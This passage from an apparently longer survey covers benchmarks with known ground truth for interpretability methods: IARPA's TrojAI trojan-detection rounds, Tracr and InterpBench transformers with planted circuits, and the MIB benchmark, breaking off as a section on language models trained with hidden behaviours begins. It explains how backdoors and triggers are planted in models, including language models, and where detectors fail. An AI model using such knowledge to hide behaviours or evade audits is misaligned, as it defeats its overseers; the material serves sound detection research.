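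The hand-built networks don't leave this doubt, and testing on one of them revealed a software error. Some of that network's inputs raise the scores of all classes equally, so they can't affect its answer. But DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, gave these inputs large attributions, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a correction at the wrong stage of the calculation. Applying it at the right stage reduced the error to zero.

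A hand-built network can also make a method look worse than it would on a trained network. When one feature cancelled another, integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network and 0.060 on trained networks that had learned the same task, even though the trained networks matched the intended behaviour less exactly. In the hand-built network, the cancellation switches a neuron off completely and leaves no gradient. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the same behaviour over many neurons, so some of the signal remains.

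## TrojAI: finding the backdoored models in a mixed set

A *backdoor*, or *trojan*, is a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular *trigger*, which makes it do what the attacker wants, such as misread a stop sign. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a trojan because the test inputs rarely contain the trigger. The explanation methods in the last section had to show which cue a model was using, but someone who gets a model from an outside supplier may only need to know whether it has a trojan.

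TrojAI was a program of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) to develop and test trojan detectors. IARPA briefed interested researchers in February 2019 and called for proposals that May. Work began in 2020, and a 2022 extension added more kinds of model and the repair of trojaned ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, states that 19,264 models were trained for the tests, about half of them with trojans.

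The ground truth is a generating factor, since the testers know which models they trained to respond to a trigger. The tests also measure false alarms because every TrojAI set includes clean models, whereas Casper's network with twelve backdoors had no clean counterpart.

### How the rounds worked

Research teams under contract wrote the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained the models and ran the tests in 24 detection rounds. A detector received one model at a time and returned a probability that the model had a trojan.

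The first rounds used classifiers of traffic signs. Later ones covered text analysis, object detection, agents trained by trial and error in simple simulated worlds, malware detection, and language models with up to 9 billion weights. These five rounds show how the numbers of models changed:

| Round | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
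| March 2021 | Judging sentiment in text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detection | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | none |

NIST published the training models with labels showing which had trojans, but withheld the test and holdout models. Teams could submit their software at most about every 12 hours. NIST ran it on machines without internet access, which prevented anyone from inspecting the test models by hand, and posted the test scores on a public leaderboard. The holdout models were meant to show whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

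NIST released fewer training models as the program went on, in some cases only one clean model and one with a trojan, because it wanted detectors that could work without hundreds of labelled examples.

Within a round, the models differed in many ways besides the trojan. The image round of February 2021 had 60 recorded parameters, including the architecture, the number of classes, the background pictures, and how often the training images contained artificial fog or rain. Some triggers were small coloured shapes, and others were colour filters over the whole picture. Some worked only on one class of sign or in one position.

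The published models had also been selected. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a collection of leftover models. Some were spares, and others missed the required accuracy or had a trigger that didn't work reliably enough. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models, more than there are in the rounds themselves.

### From cross-entropy to AUROC

The early rounds scored detectors by *cross-entropy*. If y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and the detector reports the probability p, its loss on that model is

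−[ y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ]

A detector that always answers 0.5 has an average loss of about 0.69. The target was half that, 0.345.

This score depends heavily on how confident the wrong answers are. Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 models. If it always reports 0.99 or 0.01, each mistake has a loss of 4.61 and the average loss is 0.47, which misses the target. If it reports 0.9 or 0.1 instead, each mistake has a loss of 2.30 and the average is 0.33, which meets the target with the same classifications. Teams soon learned to limit their probabilities in this way. One entry from August 2020 had an AUROC of 0.71 but a loss of 6.19, about nine times the loss from answering 0.5 every time.

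The program eventually made AUROC its main measure because AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the models. But a buyer needs a yes or no about a single model, and a detector that ranks models fairly well can still misclassify many of them. Reese and colleagues analysed the five best detectors from the August 2024 malware round, which had an average AUROC of 0.72. Their breakdown by type of model implies that these detectors flagged about 83% of the trojaned models, but also about 72% of the clean ones.

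### Looking for trojans in the weights

One of the two main families of detectors, *weight analysis*, examines a model's weights without running the model. Each detector is a classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored, typically using summary statistics of each layer's weights like those Unterthiner and colleagues used to predict accuracy. Some detectors also use each layer's singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.

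*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) takes a simpler approach that requires no knowledge of the trigger. As Reese and colleagues describe the linear method, it writes all of a model's weights as one long list T and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(W·T + b))

where W and b are fitted to the labelled models. There are far more weights than labelled models, so the method first picks the 25 blocks of weights that best separate trojaned from clean models, and then the 1,000 best individual weights within them.

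Neurons in networks trained from different seeds don't correspond, so the weights at a given place in such a list don't either. Comparing activations raises the same problem. Sorting the weights in each block by size avoids this problem but discards their positions. The table shows the effect of sorting on AUROC for some TrojAI models and for models from a separate 2022 competition.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
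|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformers, traffic signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, TrojAI September 2022 | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformers, TrojAI September 2022 | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting helped a lot when the models started from random weights, but hurt when they started from a public pre-trained model. Models with the same base model keep their neurons in roughly the same places, so, as in the fixed-seed zoos, the positions carry information that sorting discards. NIST knew that a shared base model made trojans easier to find in the weights, so it trained models from scratch whenever it could, but this was too expensive for language models.

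### Reconstructing the trigger

*Trigger inversion* runs the model on some clean inputs and searches, usually with gradients, for one small change that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on all of them. A trojaned model has been trained to respond to such a change, so the search should find one more easily than in a clean model. The detector then uses how small the change is and how reliably it works to estimate whether the model is trojaned.

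The search can be very slow because the attacker's chosen answer is unknown. K-Arm, from a team at Purdue University, works on one candidate answer at a time and prioritises those whose trigger is already small or shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with two earlier tools that search every answer in full. Object detection is harder because a model proposes many boxes in each picture and any of them could be the target. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's ODSCAN concentrates on the boxes that respond most and takes a few hundred seconds.

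Text poses a different problem because a word can't change by a small amount. PICCOLO replaces each unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which gradients can adjust. For language models that write whole answers, BAIT searches for the response the attacker planted instead of the trigger. Each word in a planted response makes the next one unusually predictable, so BAIT tries every possible first token and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens that follow.

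### Results on larger models

The next table gives AUROC for a detector based on weight statistics, the linear classifier in its standard form, and the best trigger-inversion method. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no score.

| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
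| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models, but is much less effective on large ones, where a trojan changes too small a part of the model. Trigger inversion takes more computing and was arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew. Purdue's methods scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds from June 2020 to February 2023. But much depended on the implementation, and another team's inversion methods scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of the same image rounds.

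It is unclear how much model size itself makes backdoors harder to detect, because NIST released fewer labelled models for training detectors as the models grew, and weight analysis depends on those examples. One comparison that held the dataset and trigger type fixed found that detection got worse with size. But the architectures also differed, and larger models produce more features, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting.

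The linear classifier's score fell from 0.96 in the August 2022 object-detection round to 0.52 in the February 2023 one, and size doesn't explain this drop either. The classifier had apparently learned how trojans looked in one narrow population. The August models had two architectures and a single dataset, which Reese and colleagues say favours detectors trained on example models, while the February round used several datasets and more architectures.

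The perfect score on language models came from a test set of only 12 models. If half had trojans, a detector that guessed at random would rank them perfectly one time in 924, so luck is unlikely to explain the score. But the trojans were easy to find because the models had memorized their triggers so thoroughly. Given the word "mercury", one model would always add "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger phrase. NIST then made trojans that changed the meaning of an answer, for example by steering it into an advertisement, with no fixed wording to find. Despite the perfect score, the final report calls trojans in large language models an unsolved security problem.

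### Detectors fitted to one round

After the first round, NIST used the holdout models to check whether teams had overfitted to the test set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), its notice to participants, reports that several teams also met the target on the holdout models, so the teams as a group had not overfitted.

A later analysis of the February 2021 image round also found that detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models. Submissions from the Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team show how hidden models help. After a poor start, the team submitted three detectors that did very well on the training models but badly on both hidden sets. Its next detector did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target.

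Hidden models protect against tuning to the public set, and a second hidden set does the same for tuning to the leaderboard. But all three sets came from the same process, so they share any confound it introduced. If NIST had accidentally trained its trojaned models slightly longer than its clean ones, a detector that only estimated training time would do well on all three sets. Testing the detector on models made in a different way could expose the mistake, while adding more hidden models from the same process wouldn't.

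Each TrojAI round changed how the models were made, so the testers could try detectors on models made differently from those they were built for. They ran detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. One team's detectors did well on the December models they were built for but poorly on those from August and February. Detectors that SRI International built for February did poorly on both earlier sets. The Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team improved with time, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. All the models were image classifiers from a single year, and the test sets were hidden throughout. NIST warns on its website that leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

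Methods transferred even less well between domains. One SRI detector analysed how a model's weights would change in response to inputs containing candidate triggers. Its AUROC was 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers and 0.91 on PDF malware detectors, but 0.51 on the February 2023 object detectors. Reese and colleagues say that adapting to a new domain took the teams significant work even when they kept the same basic technique.

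One of the successes was SRI's detector for trained agents, which examined how strongly each part of an agent's view affected its choice of action. Seeing lava made clean agents less likely to move towards it, but trojaned agents lacked this aversion. The detector scored 0.99 on one set of agents and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on agents from new environments. It may have transferred because it relied on how the trojan changed the agent's behaviour, though lava was the danger in both sets.

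### Clean models with triggers of their own

False alarms were a major problem throughout the program, and some were arguably correct. A model can learn a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses *natural trojans*. A trigger-inversion tool that finds one loses points because the testers labelled the model clean, even though the pattern it found really does change the model's answers.

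A model's label records whether the testers planted a trojan during training, but trigger inversion measures how the model behaves, so it can flag a clean model that has a natural trojan. Trigger success rates don't always separate trojaned models from clean ones. In object detection, small patches can fool clean models more than 50% of the time, and the triggers that ODSCAN reconstructed from trojaned models often worked only 50 to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also considers the model's confidence in each affected box.

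Another Purdue tool, Ex-Ray, tries to distinguish natural triggers from injected ones. For a pair of classes, it finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the normal difference between them, meaning that swapping those neurons' activations between the classes makes the model swap its answers. If the classes were two people who differed only in their noses, these would be the neurons that respond to noses. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that the suspected trigger acts through. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41% and another by 25%.

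Those gains help if the aim is to detect tampering. But someone deciding whether a model is safe to use might also want to know about natural trojans, and for them Ex-Ray removes useful warnings.

NIST tried to reduce the ambiguity by training the models to high accuracy, so that ordinary mistakes would look less like trojans, and by making them more resistant to *adversarial examples*, inputs altered to fool a model that hasn't been tampered with. Reese and colleagues say the ambiguity persisted. These measures also make the test models less like those a buyer would encounter, since many ordinary models have had no such training.

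In the March 2021 text round, some of the models labeled clean turned out to be poisoned. Reese and colleagues left that round out of their later analysis for this reason and because teams had solved it immediately.

### Inside trojaned models, and triggers that sometimes fail

Researchers in the program studied how trojans work internally. In trojaned versions of BERT, they found that the trigger word draws the model's attention regardless of the surrounding text. In image classifiers, they found groups of neurons that were active together and formed a shortcut between early and late layers. Both patterns helped to distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. The program also tried linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of a trojan in a model's activations. NIST scored detectors only on whether a model had a trojan, so a detector could be right without identifying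 how the trojan worked.

Trojans whose triggers work only part of the time still matter. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which even unreliable backdoors made it much easier to get language models to ignore their safety training. In the Android malware round, detectors did better on these weak trojans. They were correct in 94% of cases for the 19 trojaned models whose trigger succeeded less than about 17% of the time, compared with 86% for the other 41 trojaned models. That isn't enough to show that weak trojans are easier to find, because nobody set the success rate directly and the two groups may differ in other ways. NIST also excluded models whose triggers were too unreliable, so the leaderboards provide little evidence about weak trojans in general.

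### The program's lessons on test design

NIST analysed which properties of a model made detectors fail. It fitted a decision tree to each good detector's right and wrong answers, then estimated how much each property contributed. In the September 2022 image round, for example, detectors were correct on 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more.

Some conclusions reversed between rounds. In February 2021, detectors had more trouble with less accurate models and with models whose training images had less fog and rain. In September 2022, they had more trouble with more accurate models and with models whose training images had more fog and rain. Reese and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have changed, but also that the later dataset was better balanced, since the earlier round had not controlled the fog and rain settings and most of its models had low values.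 They therefore trust the later results more and recommend controlling such factors in advance.

It is hard to balance a set of models across so many factors. The relevant settings of the February 2021 round allow about 900 million combinations, but the analysis covered about 300 models. Even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on a powerful processor. NIST therefore wrote software that identifies which additional models would most improve a set's balance.

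Running many detectors doesn't make up for having few models. In a September 2024 round with simulated agents, the analysis lists one trigger pattern as especially hard to detect, with 29% accuracy over 17 results. But there were 17 detectors, so all those results come from a single model, and something else about that model could explain the low accuracy.

NIST also hoped to measure progress by running old detectors on new models. It had required teams to package each detector with all the software it needed, partly so that the detectors would remain usable after the competition. But detectors from earlier image rounds failed to load the September 2022 models, because the software library used to build the models had changed.

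## Tracr and InterpBench: transformers whose circuits are known

Some methods try to describe how a model works, which TrojAI's detectors didn't have to do. To test these methods, we need models whose internal mechanism we already know. Ordinary training doesn't give us that knowledge, as the dispute over how tiny networks do clock arithmetic shows, so researchers have made transformers whose mechanism they chose in advance. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, turns a readable program directly into weights. InterpBench is a collection of transformers trained to follow the steps of such programs while resembling ordinary networks more closely than Tracr's do.

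### Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Circuit-discovery methods treat a transformer as a graph and try to find the nodes and edges that carry out a given task. The nodes are the transformer's attention heads and *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, which process each position in the text separately). An edge connects two nodes if the earlier one's output can feed into the later one.

The basic experiment is *activation patching*. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and saves its activations, then runs it on another input, the base, but replaces one node's activations with the saved ones. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain the idea in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose we think one node computes a + b and a later node adds c. Let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the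 source 10, 20, 30. If we are right, patching the first node gives 30 + 3 = 33. If the node computes b + c instead, we get 1 + 50 = 51, and if the network doesn't use the node at all, we still get 6. Without patching, all three networks give the same correct sums.

An *interchange intervention* replaces a node's activation with its activation on another real input. Researchers sometimes use the node's average activation (*mean ablation*) or zero (*zero ablation*) instead.

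The InterpBench evaluation compares five circuit-discovery methods:

- *ACDC* works backwards from the output, patches one edge at a time, and discards the edge if the output changes by less than a threshold.
- *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) saves time by estimating the effect of every edge at once from gradients. If a is the activation that an edge carries and L measures the output, the estimate is (a_source − a_base) · ∂L/∂a.
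- *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two runs, because the gradient at a single point can be misleading.
- *Node subnetwork probing* trains a mask that switches nodes on or off, with a penalty for keeping too many.
- *Edge subnetwork probing* does the same for edges.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) starts from programs in RASP, a small language designed to match what transformers can do. RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate instruction selects positions for each position to draw on and averages their values, as an attention head does.

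Their main example calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark (MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

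Tracr represents the program as a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It translates every instruction into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts, and arranges these in layers so that each value is computed before it is used. It reserves space for every variable in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. Finally, it writes out the weight matrices. For the "x" program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

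The circuit of a compiled network is known, but its weights look nothing like those of a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero. Each variable has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks are thought to store features in *superposition*, where features overlap because there are more of them than dimensions. Compiled weights are also so regular that another network can be trained to translate them back into RASP. The one in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. A circuit-discovery method could benefit from the same regularity and then fail on a trained network.

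Lindner and colleagues tried to make the compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, and penalised changes to any layer's output. The "x" program needed only six dimensions to work as well as before. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). The original model stored each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed model apparently stored it as a single number. Even this restricted training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described the model exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

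### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train all of a transformer's weights from scratch, using a loss that rewards the model for following the chosen circuit.

The circuit serves as a *high-level causal model*, a graph of steps that gives the correct output for any input and after any swap between two inputs. For most of InterpBench, this model is a Tracr transformer. Gupta and colleagues map each of its nodes to a part of the new network. Each MLP maps to the MLP in the same layer, and each attention head maps to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new network has up to four heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads are left over and should do nothing.

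Each step of training uses a base input b and a source input s. Write H for the high-level model, N for the network being trained, and N(b; V ← s) for the network's output on b when part V has its activations from s. There are three loss terms:

1. The *behaviour loss* compares N(b) with the correct output for b. This is ordinary training.
2. The *interchange loss* picks a node V in the circuit and swaps it in both models. It compares N(b; V′ ← s) with H(b; V ← s), where V′ is the part of the network mapped to V.
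3. The *strictness loss* picks a part U that isn't in the circuit, swaps it, and compares N(b; U ← s) with the correct output for b. Since U should have no role, the swap should make no difference.

The first two terms come from an earlier method, interchange intervention training (IIT). Adding the third term, which is new, gives *strict* interchange intervention training (SIIT).

To see why the third term is needed, suppose that the circuit has one node, which should compute 3x + 2. The trained network adds up the outputs of three nodes, which compute 3x + 2, x and −x. The last two cancel, so the network's answers are always right. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, the normal output is 5. Swapping the first node gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the high-level model predicts, so IIT detects no error. But swapping the second node gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The strictness loss penalises this, because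 swapping a node outside the circuit should leave the output at 5.

Gupta and colleagues trained the models until they passed every swap in a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

### The 86 models and how well they follow their circuits

The October 2025 version of InterpBench has 86 models. Of these, 85 follow Tracr circuits made from 26 programs written with the help of GPT-4 and 59 programs from an existing collection called TracrBench. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, sorting words into positive and negative by their emojis, and checking whether numbers are prime. The last model follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI. Its task is *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store,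 John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One step of the circuit detects that "John" appears twice, another passes this on, and a third favours the name that isn't repeated.

The published evaluation covers only 16 of the Tracr-based models, plus some checks on the IOI model. In all 17, no single node outside the circuit changed the output in more than 9% of swaps, and most never changed it. Models trained with plain IIT often had outside nodes with large effects.

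The results are worse when all the outside nodes are replaced at once. With mean ablation, the 14 classification models were between 63% and 100% accurate. The two models that output numbers did worse. The one for the "x" program was never within 0.05 of the correct value, although it was within 0.25 about 84% of the time. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations together can put any network into states it has never been in before. That may be the whole explanation, but the strictness loss used in training also swapped only one outside node at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that one outside node could therefore learn to supply whatever was missing when another was swapped. They proposed including each outside node in the swap with a probability of 50%. Gupta and colleagues adopted this for the 69 newer models, but the models in the published evaluation were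 trained without it.

Are the trained models more realistic than the compiled ones? Gupta and colleagues compared both with networks trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way:

| Model | Difference in weight distribution | Correlation of accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The first column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight distributions of one MLP and its ordinarily trained counterpart for the "x" program, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The second column, averaged over five tasks, comes from running ACDC at various thresholds, ablating the nodes it rejected, and checking whether accuracy rose and fell as it did in the ordinary network. SIIT produces networks far closer to ordinarily trained ones than compilation does, though its strictness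 loss seems to make them slightly less realistic than IIT networks.

### How the circuit-discovery methods ranked

Because it is known whether each edge in these models is in the circuit, Gupta and colleagues could score each method with an AUROC over edges. They then tested whether the methods' scores differed across the 16 models. The effect size in the table is the probability that the first method's AUROC on a randomly chosen model is higher than the second's on another, with 0.5 meaning no difference.

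| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC and EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| ACDC and edge subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| ACDC and node subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC and EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG and edge subnetwork probing | 0.514 | 0.31 |
| EAP-IG and EAP | 0.889 | 0.0006 |
| Edge and node subnetwork probing | 0.645 | 0.016 |

ACDC, EAP-IG and edge subnetwork probing perform best, with similar results. Node subnetwork probing comes next, and plain EAP is clearly last. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than every other method except EAP-IG.

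ACDC's lead over edge subnetwork probing is somewhat doubtful. The paper names the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 models on each side, an effect size of 0.541 would give a p-value of about 0.7 in that test, not the reported 0.028. The published values instead fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the methods model by model. The smallest, 0.000031 for edge subnetwork probing against EAP, is 2/2¹⁶, the lowest value that test can give for 16 pairs. Pairing is the better choice because some models are harder than others for every method. So ACDC probably did have a small but fairly regular advantage, but a p-value of 0.028 would not be significant after a standard correction for the ten comparisons made.

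The benchmark may also favour some methods for reasons that have little to do with ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because the models were trained until they made no errors. Unlike ACDC, plain EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients. An earlier comparison on circuits worked out by hand found subnetwork probing about as good as ACDC. InterpBench may have revealed a real difference that the earlier test was too small to detect, or its training method may have created the difference. EAP-IG did well even though it also uses gradients, so small gradients don't make every gradient-based method fail. Node subnetwork probing was also at a disadvantage because it selects only nodes, and the scoring counted an edge as selected whenever both its ends were, even if the circuit doesn't use that edge.

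ACDC identified nodes at least as well on the compiled version as on the trained version in almost every case, and it did at least as well on edges in all but five cases. The two versions have the same intended circuit, so a benchmark made only of compiled models would tend to overstate how well ACDC works on trained ones, which supports the case for training new models.

### Scoring circuits without a known answer

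InterpBench's models are tiny, and researchers mostly want to understand language models that weren't trained to have a particular circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, tests methods on such models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, describes the benchmark's two tracks.

In the circuit track, entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or a score for each component from which the organisers can build them. With no known circuit to compare these with, the benchmark measures *faithfulness*, or how much of the model's performance survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

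faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, N is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 performs as well as the whole model. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so methods score higher when they rank the most important components first.

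In the other track, entrants try to locate a variable inside a model, such as whether it has to carry a 1 when adding 12 and 9. They submit the location and a *featurizer*, a function that converts the activations there into a more interpretable form. The organisers then swap the variable's value between inputs and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. This is much like InterpBench's interchange loss, except that nobody trained the model to contain the variable.

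MIB includes one model from InterpBench, a transformer trained to implement the IOI circuit, and scores proposed circuits against the known one by AUROC. The rest of its circuit track has no known circuits to score against. In the 2025 competition, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Both techniques could make a circuit match the model's behavior more closely without bringing it closer to the correct circuit.

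In the variable track, non-linear featurizers greatly improved results. They may have found variables that simpler functions missed, but a more flexible function can also more easily construct a variable from information that the model doesn't use in that form. Swaps on a model with a known mechanism could help distinguish these possibilities, though the mechanisms in InterpBench models are specified only down to whole heads and MLPs.

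### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Researchers who judge a circuit by its faithfulness assume that a circuit which preserves the behaviour is the one responsible for it. Suppose two heads both supply the name "Mary" and the next layer needs only one of them. Two circuits, each containing one of the heads, would then be equally faithful, and neither would describe everything the network does.

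*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, shows the extent of this problem by applying two strategies to small networks. The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The second strategy starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for it inside the network. Several algorithms matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and one algorithm could match several different parts of the network.

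This is a difficulty for InterpBench as well as MIB, because Gupta and colleagues use perfect agreement under interchange interventions to certify that a network follows its circuit. If several algorithms can pass that test, the intended one correctly describes the network but may not be the only one that does.

The strictness loss addresses part of the objection. In most of the 16 models, swapping any node in the circuit often changes the output, and swapping any other node hardly ever does. A method that reports a very different set of nodes is therefore wrong about which parts matter, at least when nodes are swapped one at a time. But the training doesn't fix how a node works internally. One set of weights determines where an attention head looks and another determines what it copies, and the network is free to solve the task with either. The evaluation allows for this by counting the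 whole head if a method selects any part of it.

The answer key isn't perfect even for whole nodes. The circuit for the simplest task, which returns the input unchanged, includes a node that had no measurable effect when swapped. A method that left this node out would lose points despite being right about what the network uses.

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They knew the rules that generated the proofs and could vary the names and irrelevant facts without changing the logic. They asked whether an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero had the same circuits.

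The answer depended on how Sheng and Fu compared the networks. The lists of each network's ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped a lot, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them made the list. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. For example, if the same 50 heads tied for first place in both networks, a rule that always took the ten with the lowest index numbers would produce identical lists, while random selection would produce lists that shared only two heads on average. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low from the start and sometimes close to chance.

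Other findings were more robust. When Sheng and Fu ranked training conditions by circuit size, repeated extractions gave consistent rankings. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in those for single rules. Ablating these components in a sparse network made it worse at combined proofs but left it mostly able to do single-rule proofs. The experiment thus confirmed a prediction based on the circuits, even though nobody knew the true circuit. Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report which kind of circuit they extracted, how they extracted it and how they compared it with others.

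Models with known circuits can show which of these choices bring a method closer to the right answer. But InterpBench also involves similar choices, such as whether to score attention heads or their parts, and how to turn a list of nodes into a list of edges.

### Whether the results carry over

A benchmark network trained in the ordinary way is realistic, but it may not have learned the expected algorithm. Forcing it to learn a particular algorithm removes that uncertainty, but the training or the algorithm may not resemble anything in ordinary networks.

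Nodes inside and outside the IOI circuit are much easier to tell apart in the InterpBench version than in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, swapping a node in the published circuit changed the output by an average of 0.028 on the measure Gupta and colleagues used, against 0.009 for nodes outside it (excluding the first layer's MLP, as they did). Some outside nodes had more effect than nodes in the circuit. In the InterpBench version, a typical node in the circuit had an effect of 0.99 and outside nodes had practically none. A method that easily separates the two groups in InterpBench could still struggle with GPT-2, where many more components contribute to the output. The published GPT-2 circuit may also be incomplete, an uncertainty that InterpBench was meant to avoid.

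Each InterpBench model also performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because there would be too few features for the results to mean much. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to address this by training several circuits into one network so that the circuits had to share an MLP. They hoped its neurons would each respond to unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do, but ran out of time to check.

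The tests are still useful despite these limits. If a method can't find a circuit in a small network trained to keep that circuit separate from everything else, its users need a reason to trust it on a language model. There may be such a reason, as there could be for plain EAP if small gradients are to blame, but someone has to demonstrate it. A high score also needs checking. A higher score on a test of a language model's abilities, such as answering exam questions, is usually progress in itself, but a circuit-discovery method could raise its InterpBench score by adapting to the peculiarities of SIIT. Researchers therefore still need the checks they would use without a benchmark, such as looking for alternative explanations, adding controls and repeating the result on other kinds of model.

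Gupta is harsher on a personal website, answering the question of whether InterpBench was useful with "Not really. Things don't scale." The team took a long time to make the method work even on Tracr's small programs. The number of possible swaps also grows exponentially with the number of spare nodes, so a network with 20 of them has more than a million subsets to test. Sampling subsets at random, as was done for the newer models, reduces the computation but no longer checks every combination.

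Others still use the approach at the scale where it works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) studies when two networks have the same interpretation. It compiles RASP programs with Tracr and turns the results into transformers with more realistic weights. It helps to have pairs of networks known to implement the same program, which ordinary training can't guarantee.

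## AuditBench: 56 language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can specify the mechanism of a small transformer like those in InterpBench, but not that of a language model with 70 billion weights. They can instead train the larger model to misbehave in a particular way and test whether an investigator discovers the behaviour. The planted behaviour is then the ground truth, though how the model produces it remains unknown. A tool is useful if it helps the investigator describe the behaviour correctly.

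### An auditing game with one model

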